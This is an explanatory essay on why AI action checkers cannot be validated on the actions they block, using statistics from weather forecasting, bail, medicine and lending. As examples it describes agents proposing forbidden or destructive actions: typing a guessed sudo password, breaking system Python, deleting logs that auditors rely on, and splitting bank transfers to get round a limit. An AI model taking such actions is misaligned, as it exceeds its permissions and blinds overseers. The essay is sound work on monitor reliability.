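# No ground truth for the actions an AI safety checker rejects

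## Which predictions of an action checker are ever tested

An action checker is a safety system that examines each action an AI system proposes, such as a click, a shell command or an email, and allows or blocks it before it runs. Some checkers use a world model to predict what will happen if the AI takes a given action in a given situation, and block the action if the predicted consequence is bad enough. People normally judge how far to trust a predictor by comparing its predictions with ground truth, the outcome that really occurred. A blocked action never runs, so nobody can check whether the prediction of harm was right.

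Most of the predictors that people rely on do not have this gap. Weather forecasts are the best-known example.

### Scoring a rain forecast

A forecast has to be precise enough to test. The National Weather Service's *What Does Probability of Precipitation Mean?* defines the chance of rain as the probability that at least 0.01 inch of precipitation falls at a given point during a specified period of one to twelve hours. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain at the airport on Tuesday afternoon, anyone can check that forecast against a rain gauge there.

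One Tuesday settles very little, though. If it rains, 70% looks good, but 95% would have looked better. If it stays dry, the forecaster had allowed for that three times in ten. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a World Meteorological Organization body, accordingly advises scoring a whole set of probability forecasts together. A common way to do it goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its modern form, one writes the outcome o as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, subtracts it from the forecast probability p, squares the difference and averages over all n forecasts:

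BS = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Here is an invented week:

| Day | Forecast p | Outcome o | (p − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.7 | 1 (rain) | 0.09 |
| Tuesday | 0.7 | 0 (dry) | 0.49 |
| Wednesday | 0.9 | 1 (rain) | 0.01 |
| Thursday | 0.2 | 0 (dry) | 0.04 |
| Friday | 0.1 | 0 (dry) | 0.01 |

The squares add up to 0.64, so the Brier score is 0.128. A forecaster who could not tell the days apart and said 0.4 every day, because it rained on two days in five, would have scored 0.24. Brier made the same comparison with ten actual forecasts and got 0.19, against 0.42 for a constant forecast. His version also counts the error on "no rain", which doubles both his figures.

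The score also gives the forecaster no reason to exaggerate. If the true probability of rain is q and the forecaster announces p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest when p equals q, and forecasters do best by announcing what they believe.

Testing a forecaster's probabilities takes many forecasts because chance can distort the results of a small sample. Suppose the chance of rain really is 70% whenever a forecaster says it is. Over ten such days, the share with rain will typically miss 0.7 by about 0.14. Over a thousand days, the typical miss falls to about 0.014, if we treat the days as independent, which is not quite true of weather. Meteorologists have large enough samples. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, checked almost 13 million rain probabilities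 from three providers over two years.

Such checks also find faults. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, studied 14 months of forecasts at 42 American locations. They found the channel's near-term probabilities well calibrated between 0.4 and 0.9, meaning that it rained about as often as forecast. Checking only that range would have missed that the probabilities were not well calibrated below 0.3 or above 0.9, and that the forecasts leaned towards rain overall.

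All of this depends on observing the weather whatever the forecaster predicted. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research illustrates yes/no forecasts with a made-up year in which forecasters predict rain on 120 days and no rain on 245. Of the days forecast to have rain, 82 are wet and 38 are dry. Of the days forecast to have no rain, 23 are wet and 222 are dry. With all four counts, one can calculate that 32% of the rain forecasts were false alarms (38 of 120) and that the forecasters caught 78% of the rainy days (82 of 105).

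### One action through a checker

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for computer-using agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard. Earlier checkers mostly checked whether an action looked dangerous on the current screen. SafePred uses a large language model as its world model to predict what the action would lead to.

When the agent proposes an action, the world model receives a description of the current screen, the action, the user's task, a set of written safety policies, the agent's plan and up to seven of its recent steps. It then writes, in ordinary language, a short-term prediction of how the screen will change and a long-term prediction of how the action will affect the whole task, for instance whether it will create a permanent obstacle. SafePred does not simulate the steps in between, because Chen and colleagues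 consider this unreliable when the interface changes or an attacker interferes with it.

Next, the model lists the policies that the predicted consequences would violate, and a fixed rule converts that list into a risk score. An action can run if its score is at or below a threshold, which is 0.7 in the published cases. Otherwise, the checker blocks the action, the world model generates an explanation of the problem and a suggested alternative, and the agent revises its plan and proposes another action.

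In one case, the user wants a shell script that makes a directory read-only, and wants it tested. The agent proposes to save the script, make it executable and run it with sudo, which grants administrator rights and prompts for a password. The world model predicts that the agent will type the literal word "password" at the prompt, which would probably fail and might leave a credential in a log. The action gets a risk score of 0.8 and does not run. On its next attempt, the agent stops at the prompt and waits for the user.

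That is surely better behaviour. But the case summary records that the world model "correctly identified" the danger, and only part of that claim can be checked. Anyone can confirm by reading the policies that typing a guessed password would break one of them. But the keystrokes listed for the rejected proposal end with the sudo command, so the model was only predicting that the agent would type a password, and the block prevented anyone from seeing whether it would. A second case uses the same phrase about a code edit that the model expected to break an application, and the checker blocked that edit too.

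*OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for computer-use agents, includes a guard with the same step as SafePred. If the guard labels a proposal unsafe, the computer does not execute it, and the agent tries again from the same state. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that such predictions are still not reliable enough, particularly over longer horizons, so testing them would be informative.

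A more ambitious design comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

- a world model, here a set of equations or a program that gives the consequences of whatever the AI does;
- a safety specification, which states in equally formal terms which of those consequences people are prepared to accept;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

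SafePred has rough counterparts to the first two, in its language model and its written policies, but it offers no proof of anything.

A proof of safety "relative to the world model" depends on how accurate that model is. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate this with a policy proved safe over n steps. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the policy will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, that bound is about 90% over 100 steps and about 37% over 1,000. The guarantee therefore needs a credible value for ε. Physics or expert audit may supply one for some systems. For a model that learned from data, the natural source is a record of predictions and outcomes, but rejected actions add nothing to that record. The proposal also calls for world models that err on the side of caution, though whether caution makes up for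 the missing outcomes is disputed.

### Two outcomes for each proposal, one of them seen

Statisticians have a notation for this situation, and Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gives the classic statement of it. Take one proposed action in the situation where the agent proposed it, and call it u. Let Y_run(u) be 1 if harm follows when the action runs and 0 if it does not. Let Y_reject(u) be the same for the case where the checker rejects it. These are potential outcomes: each is what would happen under one decision, whether or not anyone makes that decision. The causal effect of running the action is the difference, Y_run(u) − Y_reject(u). (Y_reject is not always 0. An agent that meets a refusal proposes something else, and the something else may do harm.)

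The checker either allows an action or rejects it, so an observer sees only one of the two values. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

He adds that people may still know something about the unseen value even though they cannot observe it. Someone who flicks a light switch feels sure that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. That confidence is reasonable, but it rests on an assumption, and it would disappear if the light had been flickering on its own all evening. Many rejected actions are like the light switch. For example, people know what erasing a disk that has no backup would do without having to try it. The sudo case is more like the flickering light, because the outcome depends on what a language model would have typed next.

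Every proposal leaves one outcome unobserved, but the effect on the checker is uneven. Its world model predicts Y_run, the consequence of running the action, and that prediction determines whether Y_run is ever observed.

| World model's prediction | Checker's decision | Outcome if run | Outcome if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Runs | Observable | Never seen |
| Harmful | Rejected | Never seen | Observable |

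An action checker's prediction is tested only when it judges an action safe and lets it run. If that prediction is wrong, harm follows and somebody may notice. The checker blocks actions it judges harmful, so those predictions go untested whether they are right or wrong.

If every day with a forecast of rain were cancelled, the forecasters in the made-up year above would see the weather only on the 245 days when they predicted no rain. They could still report that 23 of those days, or 9%, turned out wet. But they couldn't divide the other 120 days into 82 rainy and 38 dry ones, so they couldn't calculate the false-alarm figure of 32%. They also couldn't calculate that they had forecast 78% of the rainy days, because the total number of rainy days includes those 82. A checker's log similarly has what statisticians call selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which cases have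 a recorded outcome.

With a numerical score, the untested region is everything above the threshold. An action that scores 0.6 runs, and its consequences can count for or against the model. An action that scores 0.8 does not. It would be convenient if good performance below 0.7 vouched for performance above it, but The Weather Channel's probabilities went wrong precisely at the ends of the range. (SafePred's score measures severity and is not a probability, so one could not compute a Brier score from it directly even with every outcome available.)

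*Kepler* (2026), by contrast, describes an agent that always goes ahead. The agent plays the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, and its world model attempts a prediction before each move. After the move runs, software compares the prediction with what appears on the screen and cancels the rest of the plan if they don't match. The software can detect wrong predictions because the agent acts on them. But running a move isn't enough to test the model. If the model makes no prediction, the move runs anyway and the software labels it unverified.

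### Slow harm and unnoticed harm

Accepted actions can also lack a proper score, and one reason is that harm can take time to appear. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that upgrades the base Python installation on a machine so that a project will run. The upgrade works and everything looks fine at first, so anyone who scored the action after five minutes would have marked it safe. Later it turns out to have broken package managers and critical services that depended on the old version, and the repair may mean reinstalling the system.

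The other reason is that nobody notices the harm. Some harms are hard to detect by nature. For example, an agent that deletes log files may leave future auditors unable to trace what happened. Chen and colleagues' criteria for long-term risks reflect this. They include whether an action makes future problems harder to detect and whether it reduces people's ability to review or correct the system's work.

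These are serious difficulties for anyone testing a checker, because harm that nobody has yet seen is recorded as safety. But in both cases the harm has happened. The services broke or the logs are missing, and a longer wait or a better monitor could in principle reveal it. If the checker had blocked the upgrade, no amount of waiting would reveal what the upgrade would have done to that machine on that day.

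### This kind of action, or this action

One might ask what happens when actions similar to a rejected one run in similar situations, or what would have happened if the rejected action itself had run.

Rain forecasts answer the first question. A meteorologist quoted in NPR's *Confusion With a Chance of Clarity* (2014) explains a 20% chance as rain in "two of every 10 weather situations like it". Holland makes the same distinction in what he calls the statistical solution to the fundamental problem of causal inference. Nobody can observe the effect on a particular unit, so researchers instead estimate the average effect over a population, using some units that received the treatment and others that did not.

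Chen and colleagues tested an agent with and without their checker, SafePred, on OS-Harm, a set of safety tests for computer-using agents. A language model judged that the agent complied with the safety policies in 87% of tasks without a checker and 99% with SafePred. This is decent evidence that the checker helps on average on tasks of this sort. It does not show which rejections were necessary, though for most purposes that information is not needed.

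Validating a checker, or establishing that it is good enough for its job, mostly requires answering the first question. Whoever sets the threshold is choosing a rule for thousands of future proposals and wants to know how often the actions it stops would do harm. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* asks deployers to establish a model's validity for its intended use before they trust it, and an intended use covers many cases. The second question matters in disputes about single events, such as whether the checker was right to stop a particular job, and even a perfect experiment could not fully answer it.

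The first question is easier only because data could answer it. Someone still has to decide which actions count as the same kind, since the same command to upgrade Python has very different consequences in a disposable test container and on a shared server. The question is also about what running the action would do. In *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) stresses that predicting what is likely differs from reasoning about what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions. If past log deletions were harmless but ran mostly on idle test machines, they are weak evidence about deleting the logs of a busy machine. Some actions of the kind must also have run, because if a checker rejects every log deletion, there are no deletions to count.

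## How rejections bias the data used to validate the checker

Suppose an AI agent proposes 10,000 actions. The checker rejects 500 and lets the other 9,500 run, and 19 of those do harm. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the operator eventually notices every harm. The operator still doesn't know H, the number of rejected actions that would have done harm.

| | Harmful if run | Harmless if run | Total |
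|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | H | 500 − H | 500 |
| Accepted | 19 | 9,481 | 9,500 |
| Total | H + 19 | 9,981 − H | 10,000 |

Only the accepted row is complete. The harm rate among accepted actions is 19/9,500, or 0.2%, whatever H is.

People usually judge a checker by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of rejected actions that would have been harmful, H/500. The log is consistent with any H from 0 to 500, so precision could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Recall is the share of all harmful proposals that the checker rejected, H/(H + 19), which could be anywhere from 0 to 96.3% (500/519).

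| H | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 19 | 3.8% | 50% |
| 100 | 20% | 84% |
| 500 | 100% | 96.3% |

The row for H = 1 is roughly what we would expect if the checker rejected 500 actions at random, since 0.2% of 500 is 1. So this log could come from a worthless checker and an agent that proposed only 20 harmful actions, or from an excellent checker and an agent that proposed 519.

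Accuracy and the harm rate among accepted actions can both make a checker look better than it is. The checker's decision was right for H + 9,481 of the 10,000 proposals, an accuracy of at least 94.8%. But having no checker would have been right for 9,981 − H of them, which is more whenever H is below 250. This comparison treats a needless rejection and a missed harm as equally bad, which most operators would not. The harm rate among accepted actions is the one firm number in the table, but it is a poor target because a checker that only lets the agent read files would probably achieve a lower rate without predicting harm any better.

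An operator can use the log to evaluate a stricter threshold, but not a looser one. Suppose the checker rejects every action with a risk score above 0.7, as SafePred does, and the log shows that 200 accepted actions scored between 0.6 and 0.7, of which 8 did harm. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would have stopped those 8 harmful actions and 192 harmless ones. The operator can't work out the effect of raising it to 0.8, because the checker rejected every action that scored between 0.7 and 0.8, so the log has no outcomes for them.

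### Selective labels in bail decisions

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem in machine learning, using bail as its example. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, the court never finds out whether the defendant would have skipped the hearing. The released defendants are not a random sample, so a model's score on them may not carry over to the defendants whom judges kept in jail. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people are trying to improve.

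Bail records are also incomplete because judges notice things that nobody writes down. Two defendants can look identical on paper even though the judge had a good reason to release one and jail the other.

An automatic checker may not have that defect. If software applies a fixed threshold to inputs that it also logs, the operator knows exactly why each rejected action did not run. However, a fixed threshold does not vary in strictness as judges do. A strict judge may jail the sort of defendant whom a lenient one releases, and Lakkaraju and colleagues use those differences to evaluate predictions.

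### Verification bias in medicine

Medical statisticians worked on the same problem decades earlier. A biopsy is invasive, so doctors mostly reserve it for patients whose first test looked bad. For example, doctors recommend a prostate biopsy only if a man's PSA blood test is above some threshold, so they know little about cancer in men below it. Estimating the first test's accuracy from biopsied patients alone gives a distorted answer, and statisticians call this distortion verification bias.

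Researchers have often missed verification bias in their own studies. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* reports that one review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of them. Another review found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies.

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an invented cancer screening programme:

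| Imaging result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the biopsied patients, imaging caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall (called sensitivity in medical papers) of 91%. But doctors biopsied most of the patients with abnormal images and only a tenth of the others. Begg and Greenes correct for this by assuming that cancer is equally common in biopsied and unbiopsied patients with the same imaging result. Two thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal images had cancer, which suggests about 67 cancers among all 100 patients with abnormal images. One in eight of the biopsied patients with normal images had cancer, which suggests 50 among all 400 with normal images. The corrected recall is 67/117, or 57%.

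More generally, let n₊ and n₋ be the numbers of patients who test positive and negative, and let p₊ and p₋ be the shares with the disease among those whom doctors verified. Then:

corrected recall = n₊p₊ / (n₊p₊ + n₋p₋)

The correction assumes that only the first test result influenced who had a biopsy, an assumption statisticians call "missing at random". If doctors also sent patients for biopsy because of worrying symptoms, the 40 patients with normal images who had one would be sicker than the 360 who did not, and the estimate of 50 cancers would be too high.

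A checker's log is missing the opposite data from a screening programme. Doctors mostly verify the patients who test positive, so they learn the precision of the test but little about the cancers it misses. An operator learns about every harm the checker misses but nothing about its precision, because the rejected actions never run. In the formula, n₊ is 500 and n₋p₋ is 19, but p₊ is 0/0, so the correction can't be calculated.

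*Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* calls this situation "extreme verification bias". In its example, 82 patients undergo two scans for lung cancer. Everyone with at least one positive scan has a biopsy, but the 21 patients with two negative scans do not. Nobody then knows how many of the 82 have cancer or can estimate what share of the cancers the scans found.

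A fixed threshold fully satisfies the missing-at-random assumption. Actions with the same score either all run or all get rejected, so no hidden factor can influence which of them run. The correction still fails because it also requires overlap, or positivity, which means that every kind of case must have had some chance of getting a label. When all the actions with a given score are rejected, none of them has a label that could stand in for the rest.

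With only a handful of labels, the formula would work but its estimates would be imprecise. Cronin and Vickers varied the number of cancers among the 40 biopsied patients with normal images. The corrected recall is 57% with five cancers, 77% with two, 87% with one and 100% with none. They then simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which doctors verified 10%. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a test gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The true AUC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of the corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86. A study of 100 people with complete verification would have been about as precise.

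The running example would have the same weakness. Suppose the operator chose 20 of the 500 rejected actions at random and ran them. If one did harm, the operator would estimate H at 25 and recall at 57%. If two did, the recall estimate would be 72%, and if none did, it would be zero.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

Lenders have this problem too, because an applicant who doesn't get a loan never has the chance to repay it. They traditionally use reject inference, in which a model predicts whether each refused applicant would have repaid. They then analyse the predictions together with the real outcomes, treating both as the same kind of data.

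*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) calculates the error this introduces. If a lender refuses a share r of applicants, and the model overstates repayment among those refused by ε on average, the estimated repayment rate for all applicants is too high by r × ε.

For the checker, r is 5%. Suppose that H is really 100 but a model estimates it as 200, so that ε is 20 percentage points. The estimated harm rate across all proposals is then 2.19% instead of 1.19%, which is only one percentage point too high, but estimated precision doubles from 20% to 40% and estimated recall rises from 84% to 91%. The error in the harm rate is small because it is averaged over all 10,000 proposals, 95% of which have real outcomes.

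The result also depends heavily on who or what fills in the missing outcomes. If the checker's own world model does it, all 500 rejected actions count as harmful, precision is 100% and recall is 96.3%, but the operator has merely assumed that the predictions under test are correct. If a crude model instead gives every rejected action the average harm rate of the accepted ones, H is 1 and the checker appears to reject actions at random. The operator can't tell from the log which of these is nearer the truth. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga et al., 2018) proposes filling in outcomes where human experts consistently make the same decision, provided there is reason to believe the consistency comes from expertise.

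Leaving out the refused applicants is no better. One common test of fairness asks whether creditworthy applicants from two groups are equally likely to get a loan. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that if a lender runs this test on accepted applicants only, the difference between the groups is always zero, because everybody in the data got a loan. Calculating a checker's recall from only the 9,500 accepted actions would be an equivalent mistake. The checker rejected none of the 19 harmful actions among them, so its recall would be zero, as it would be for any checker measured only on the actions it accepted.

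### How large the bias can be

The bias is hard to measure directly because doing so requires the missing outcomes. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, partly overcame this problem by using a substitute. They studied emergency patients at an American hospital. Doctors can confirm a blocked coronary artery only through cardiac catheterisation, an invasive procedure, and they ordered it in 2,437 of the visits. Using those visits alone, Schubert and colleagues trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram (ECG) whether a patient would need a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. The models did well on catheterised patients, with AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770.

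Another 65,854 visits involved neither catheterisation nor a stress test. For these, Schubert and colleagues checked whether the models' scores predicted a major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack, in the next 30 days. The AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than guessing (0.5). Patients who had an event tended to have lower risk scores than patients who didn't.

The comparison is imperfect because the outcome changed along with the patients, and a missed blockage does not always lead to an event within a month. But the substitute outcome can't be the whole explanation. A model the researchers trained at a Chinese hospital to detect acutely blocked arteries, which tend to show up on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.709 on the same untested patients and outcome. Their model for unstable angina, which can leave the ECG looking normal, had an AUC of only 0.310.

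Schubert and colleagues think the reversal comes from the reasons patients are tested. Some get a catheterisation because their ECG looks alarming. Others have a normal ECG but severe symptoms or a worrying blood test, which are not among the models' inputs. Patients with normal ECGs who get catheterised are therefore unusually likely to be ill, and a model trained only on tested patients can learn that a normal ECG is a bad sign, even though it is a good sign among untested patients.

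They also simulated this mechanism. With testing fully targeted and 70% of the illness invisible to the model, the AUC among untested patients fell to 0.38. When they gave more weight to tested patients whose model inputs resembled those of untested patients, the ranking was still backwards. Weighting by the true probability of testing worked, but the calculation used the information that the model lacked.

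A checker could go wrong in the same way if people can override it. Suppose it flags every database deletion, and an administrator approves a deletion only after confirming that there is a backup. If nobody logs the backup check, the log will contain many deletions and little harm. A world model trained on that log would probably predict that deleting databases is safe. A checker that nobody can override avoids this error, but its log will contain no deletions.

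Selection can also make a model look worse than it is. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, used patient records from American intensive care units to train a model at one hospital and estimate its error at others, where patients differed in age and ethnicity. They simulated the outcomes so they would know the true error, gave older patients a higher risk, and hid older patients' outcomes more often. A method that adjusted for the differences between hospitals but ignored the hidden outcomes overstated the model's error at every hospital. The overstatement grew as hiding depended more strongly on patients' characteristics. Because the direction of the bias varies, an operator can't correct for selection just by lowering a checker's score.

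Ulichney and Coston's method adjusts for both problems, and it had the least bias at the three hospitals whose patients differed from the original patients. It assumes that every kind of patient had some minimum chance of a recorded outcome. When they weakened that condition in one tail of a synthetic dataset, the method stayed unbiased, which suggests that a small gap in the data need not bias the estimate. But a checker that rejects every action scoring above a threshold leaves no recorded outcomes above it, and precision depends on those outcomes.

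In other respects, the operator of an automatic checker has better information than a hospital. In *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) criticize existing methods for requiring either data from the whole target population or knowledge of how the selection works, which medical researchers rarely have. The operator has both, since the log contains every proposal and the threshold is known. But even their own, less demanding method assumes that whatever can occur in the whole population can also occur among the selected cases.

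### Retraining on accepted actions

If the operator regularly retrains the checker, each new version can learn from harmful actions that the previous one let run, but the log contains no evidence that any rejection was a mistake.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove with a very small example how badly this can go. They have lending in mind, but it translates easily. Suppose that every action the agent proposes is harmless, and that the world model sees a single feature x of each action. For 90% of actions x is −1, and for 10% it is 1. The model has one parameter θ, which can be anything from 0 to some maximum B, and it estimates the probability that an action is harmless as

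σ(θx) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θx))

The checker lets an action run if θx is at least 0. Training finds the θ that minimizes average log loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to the actual outcome.

If the operator could see every outcome, the average loss would be

0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ))

The slope of this loss function is σ(θ) − 0.1. When θ is not negative, σ(θ) is at least 0.5, so the loss rises with θ and training would set θ to 0. The model would then give every action a 50% chance of being harmless. That forecast is poor, but the checker would correctly let every action run.

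Suppose that θ starts slightly above zero and that the operator sees only the outcomes of accepted actions. The checker rejects every action with x = −1, so the log contains only actions with x = 1. The loss on those is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which keeps falling as θ grows, so training pushes θ to B. If B is 5, the model gives actions with x = 1 a 99.3% chance of being harmless and actions with x = −1 a 0.7% chance. The checker blocks 90% of the actions the agent proposes, even though all of them are harmless, and the log contains no errors because every accepted action is harmless too.

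This is a worst case. It is severe partly because the model has only one parameter, which means that greater confidence about one group automatically lowers confidence about the other. A more flexible model might extend the good record of accepted actions to the rejected ones and start letting them run. But it would still have no data on the rejected actions, so this would depend on how it happened to generalise. Valdrighi and colleagues propose assuming a range for the unseen probabilities and training against the worst case within it. In a lending simulation, this came close to the results of retraining with every outcome visible.

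Bad luck alone can produce a similar result. Suppose many kinds of action each do harm 1% of the time, and an operator permanently blocks any kind that does harm in at least 5% of its first 20 runs. A single harm is enough to trigger the rule, and the chance of at least one in 20 runs is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The blocked kinds have a recorded harm rate at least five times the true one, and it stays that high because they never run again. Kinds that do no harm in their first 20 runs keep running, and their recorded rates gradually approach 1%.

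The agent may also change. Valdrighi and colleagues' example belongs to performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the population they make predictions about. Loan applicants adjust their finances to get approved, and SafePred's agent similarly revises its plan whenever the checker rejects an action. The 10,000 proposals in the log were therefore made to one version of the checker, and the agent may propose different actions to a retrained version.

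### Attempts and effects

People use the same records to judge the agent as well as the checker. In the running example, 19 of 10,000 proposals (0.19%) ended in harm, but the agent may have proposed anywhere from 19 to 519 harmful actions.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tried to measure attempts and effects separately. They gave two older open-weight language models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, access to a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger payment to get round the limit. In one version of the bank, software blocked prohibited transfers, while in the other it let them through and recorded each violation.

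When the requests required some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of scenarios in the blocking version and completed one in 41% of scenarios in the permissive version. These figures don't support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that enforcement suppressed nearly half of the agent's unsafe intentions, because the 41% comes from the version in which nothing blocked the agent. The agent may have behaved differently in the two versions. In their example, a request to move $2,000 led to two transfers of $1,000 in the permissive version and a single attempt at the full amount in the blocking one.

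The 82% is informative without the comparison. Yu and colleagues assume that the blocking software catches every prohibited transfer, so somebody who looked only at completed transfers would have seen an agent with a perfect record. (The figure itself is specific to this test. With other kinds of request, Llama 3.1's violation rate ranged from 12% to 85%.)

They could count attempts because the rule was about the transfer itself. A request to send $2,000 is over the limit whether or not the money moves. An operator can likewise count how many of the 500 rejected proposals broke an explicit rule, provided the log keeps them. This count doesn't show how many would have caused harm, which the operator needs to know before loosening the checker or switching it off. If the agent made the same 10,000 proposals with no checker, the number of harmful actions could be anywhere from 19 to 519.

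## Estimating rejected outcomes from logged actions

Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions made under one rule to estimate how another rule would perform. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, gives the example of a doctor who wants to assess a new treatment policy. A trial might be expensive or unethical, so the doctor uses records from the old policy.

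A checker's log is data of this kind. The rule that produced it, known as the logging policy, was to run only what the checker accepted. The operator wants to know the harm rate under a different rule, the target policy, which might be "run everything" or "run everything with a risk score up to 0.8". (Papers on this subject usually call a policy's options "actions". Here the options are to run a proposal or reject it, and the agent's proposed action is part of the situation.)

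Suppose that H is 200, so that we have a right answer to compare estimates with. If the agent had made the same 10,000 proposals and all of them had run, 219 would have done harm, a rate of 2.19%. The checker's true precision is then 40% (200 of 500) and its true recall is 91% (200 of 219), though the operator knows none of these figures.

### Three standard estimators

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, set out the three standard estimators. For the target policy "run everything", they need the following notation:

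- xᵢ is everything the log records about proposal i and its situation;
- Aᵢ is 1 if the proposal ran and 0 if the checker rejected it;
- Yᵢ is 1 if running the proposal does harm and 0 if it doesn't, and the log contains it only when Aᵢ is 1;
- p(xᵢ) is the propensity, the probability that the logging policy runs a proposal like this one;
- m(xᵢ) is a model's estimate of the probability that running the proposal does harm.

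Inverse propensity weighting uses only outcomes that really occurred, and gives more weight to those that were unlikely to be in the log:

V_IPW = (1/n) Σ AᵢYᵢ / p(xᵢ)

If a quarter of similar proposals ran, each one that ran counts four times, once for itself and three times for those that didn't. With a fixed threshold, every accepted action has a propensity of 1, so the 19 harms count once each. The rejected actions have a propensity of zero and no recorded outcomes, so they add nothing to the sum. The estimate is 19/10,000, or 0.19%.

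The direct method ignores the propensities and averages the model's predictions:

V_DM = (1/n) Σ m(xᵢ)

Suppose the model correctly predicts a mean harm probability of 0.2% for the accepted actions, and predicts 0.9 for every rejected action. The predictions add up to 19 harms among the accepted actions and 450 among the rejected ones, for a total of 469, so the estimate is 4.69%.

The doubly robust estimator combines the two. It starts from the model's prediction and corrects it wherever an outcome is available:

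V_DR = (1/n) Σ [m(xᵢ) + Aᵢ(Yᵢ − m(xᵢ)) / p(xᵢ)]

For an accepted action, the two m terms cancel, leaving the real outcome. For a rejected action, Aᵢ is 0, so the correction is also 0 and the prediction of 0.9 remains. The estimate is again 4.69%.

| | Harms among 9,500 accepted | Harms among 500 rejected | Harm rate if everything ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 19 | 200 | 2.19% |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 19 | 0 | 0.19% |
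| Direct method | 19 | 450 | 4.69% |
| Doubly robust | 19 | 450 | 4.69% |

The doubly robust estimator improves on the direct method when the model is wrong about accepted actions. If the model gave these actions a mean harm probability of 1%, the direct method would return 5.45%, while the doubly robust estimate would stay at 4.69%. Dudík and colleagues compared the estimators on nine classification datasets in which every option had a known, equal chance of selection. Weighting and the doubly robust method were both unbiased, and the doubly robust estimates varied less. The direct method, which used a simple linear model, had a much larger bias.

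### Why the correction disappears

The estimate is called "doubly robust" because it is guaranteed to be right on average if either the model or the propensities are right. This guarantee doesn't help the operator of an automatic checker, even though the operator knows the propensities exactly.

Let Δ be the model's error for a given proposal, and let δ = 1 − p/p̂, where p is the true propensity and p̂ is the value used in the formula. Dudík and colleagues show that the average error of the doubly robust estimate is the mean of Δ × δ. For an accepted action, p and p̂ are both 1, so δ is zero and the model's error adds nothing to the average error. For a rejected action, p is zero, so δ is 1 for any positive p̂ and the model's error remains in full. If the model predicts 0.9 where the true rate is 0.4, and these rejected actions make up 5% of proposals, they make the estimate 0.05 × 0.5, or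 2.5 percentage points, too high.

If m is the checker's own world model, the estimate is as circular as using that model to fill in the missing outcomes. The estimated precision of 450/500, or 90%, is the model's average prediction for the rejected actions. A separate model would avoid the circularity, but the estimate would then measure how closely the two models agree, and both may have been trained on the same accepted actions.

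Weighting needs no model, but *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) points out that it implicitly gives every untested option an outcome of 0. The estimate therefore depends on which outcome the operator codes as 0. If the operator records 1 for a harmless run and 0 for a harmful one, the same formula treats the 500 rejected actions as harmful instead of harmless. It then gives a harmless rate of 9,481/10,000, which implies a harm rate of 5.19%. The paper reports the same effect in an experiment, where moving all rewards from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of −1 to 0 made policies learned by simple weighting much worse.

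More data does not fix the errors caused by actions missing from the log. In one example, rewards run from −1 to 0, and a good policy averages −0.1 while a bad one averages −0.7. If at least 60% of the bad policy's choices are actions that the logging policy never took, a learning algorithm based on weighting may choose the bad policy even with unlimited data, because it counts each untested action as 0, the best possible reward.

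### Rare runs and large weights

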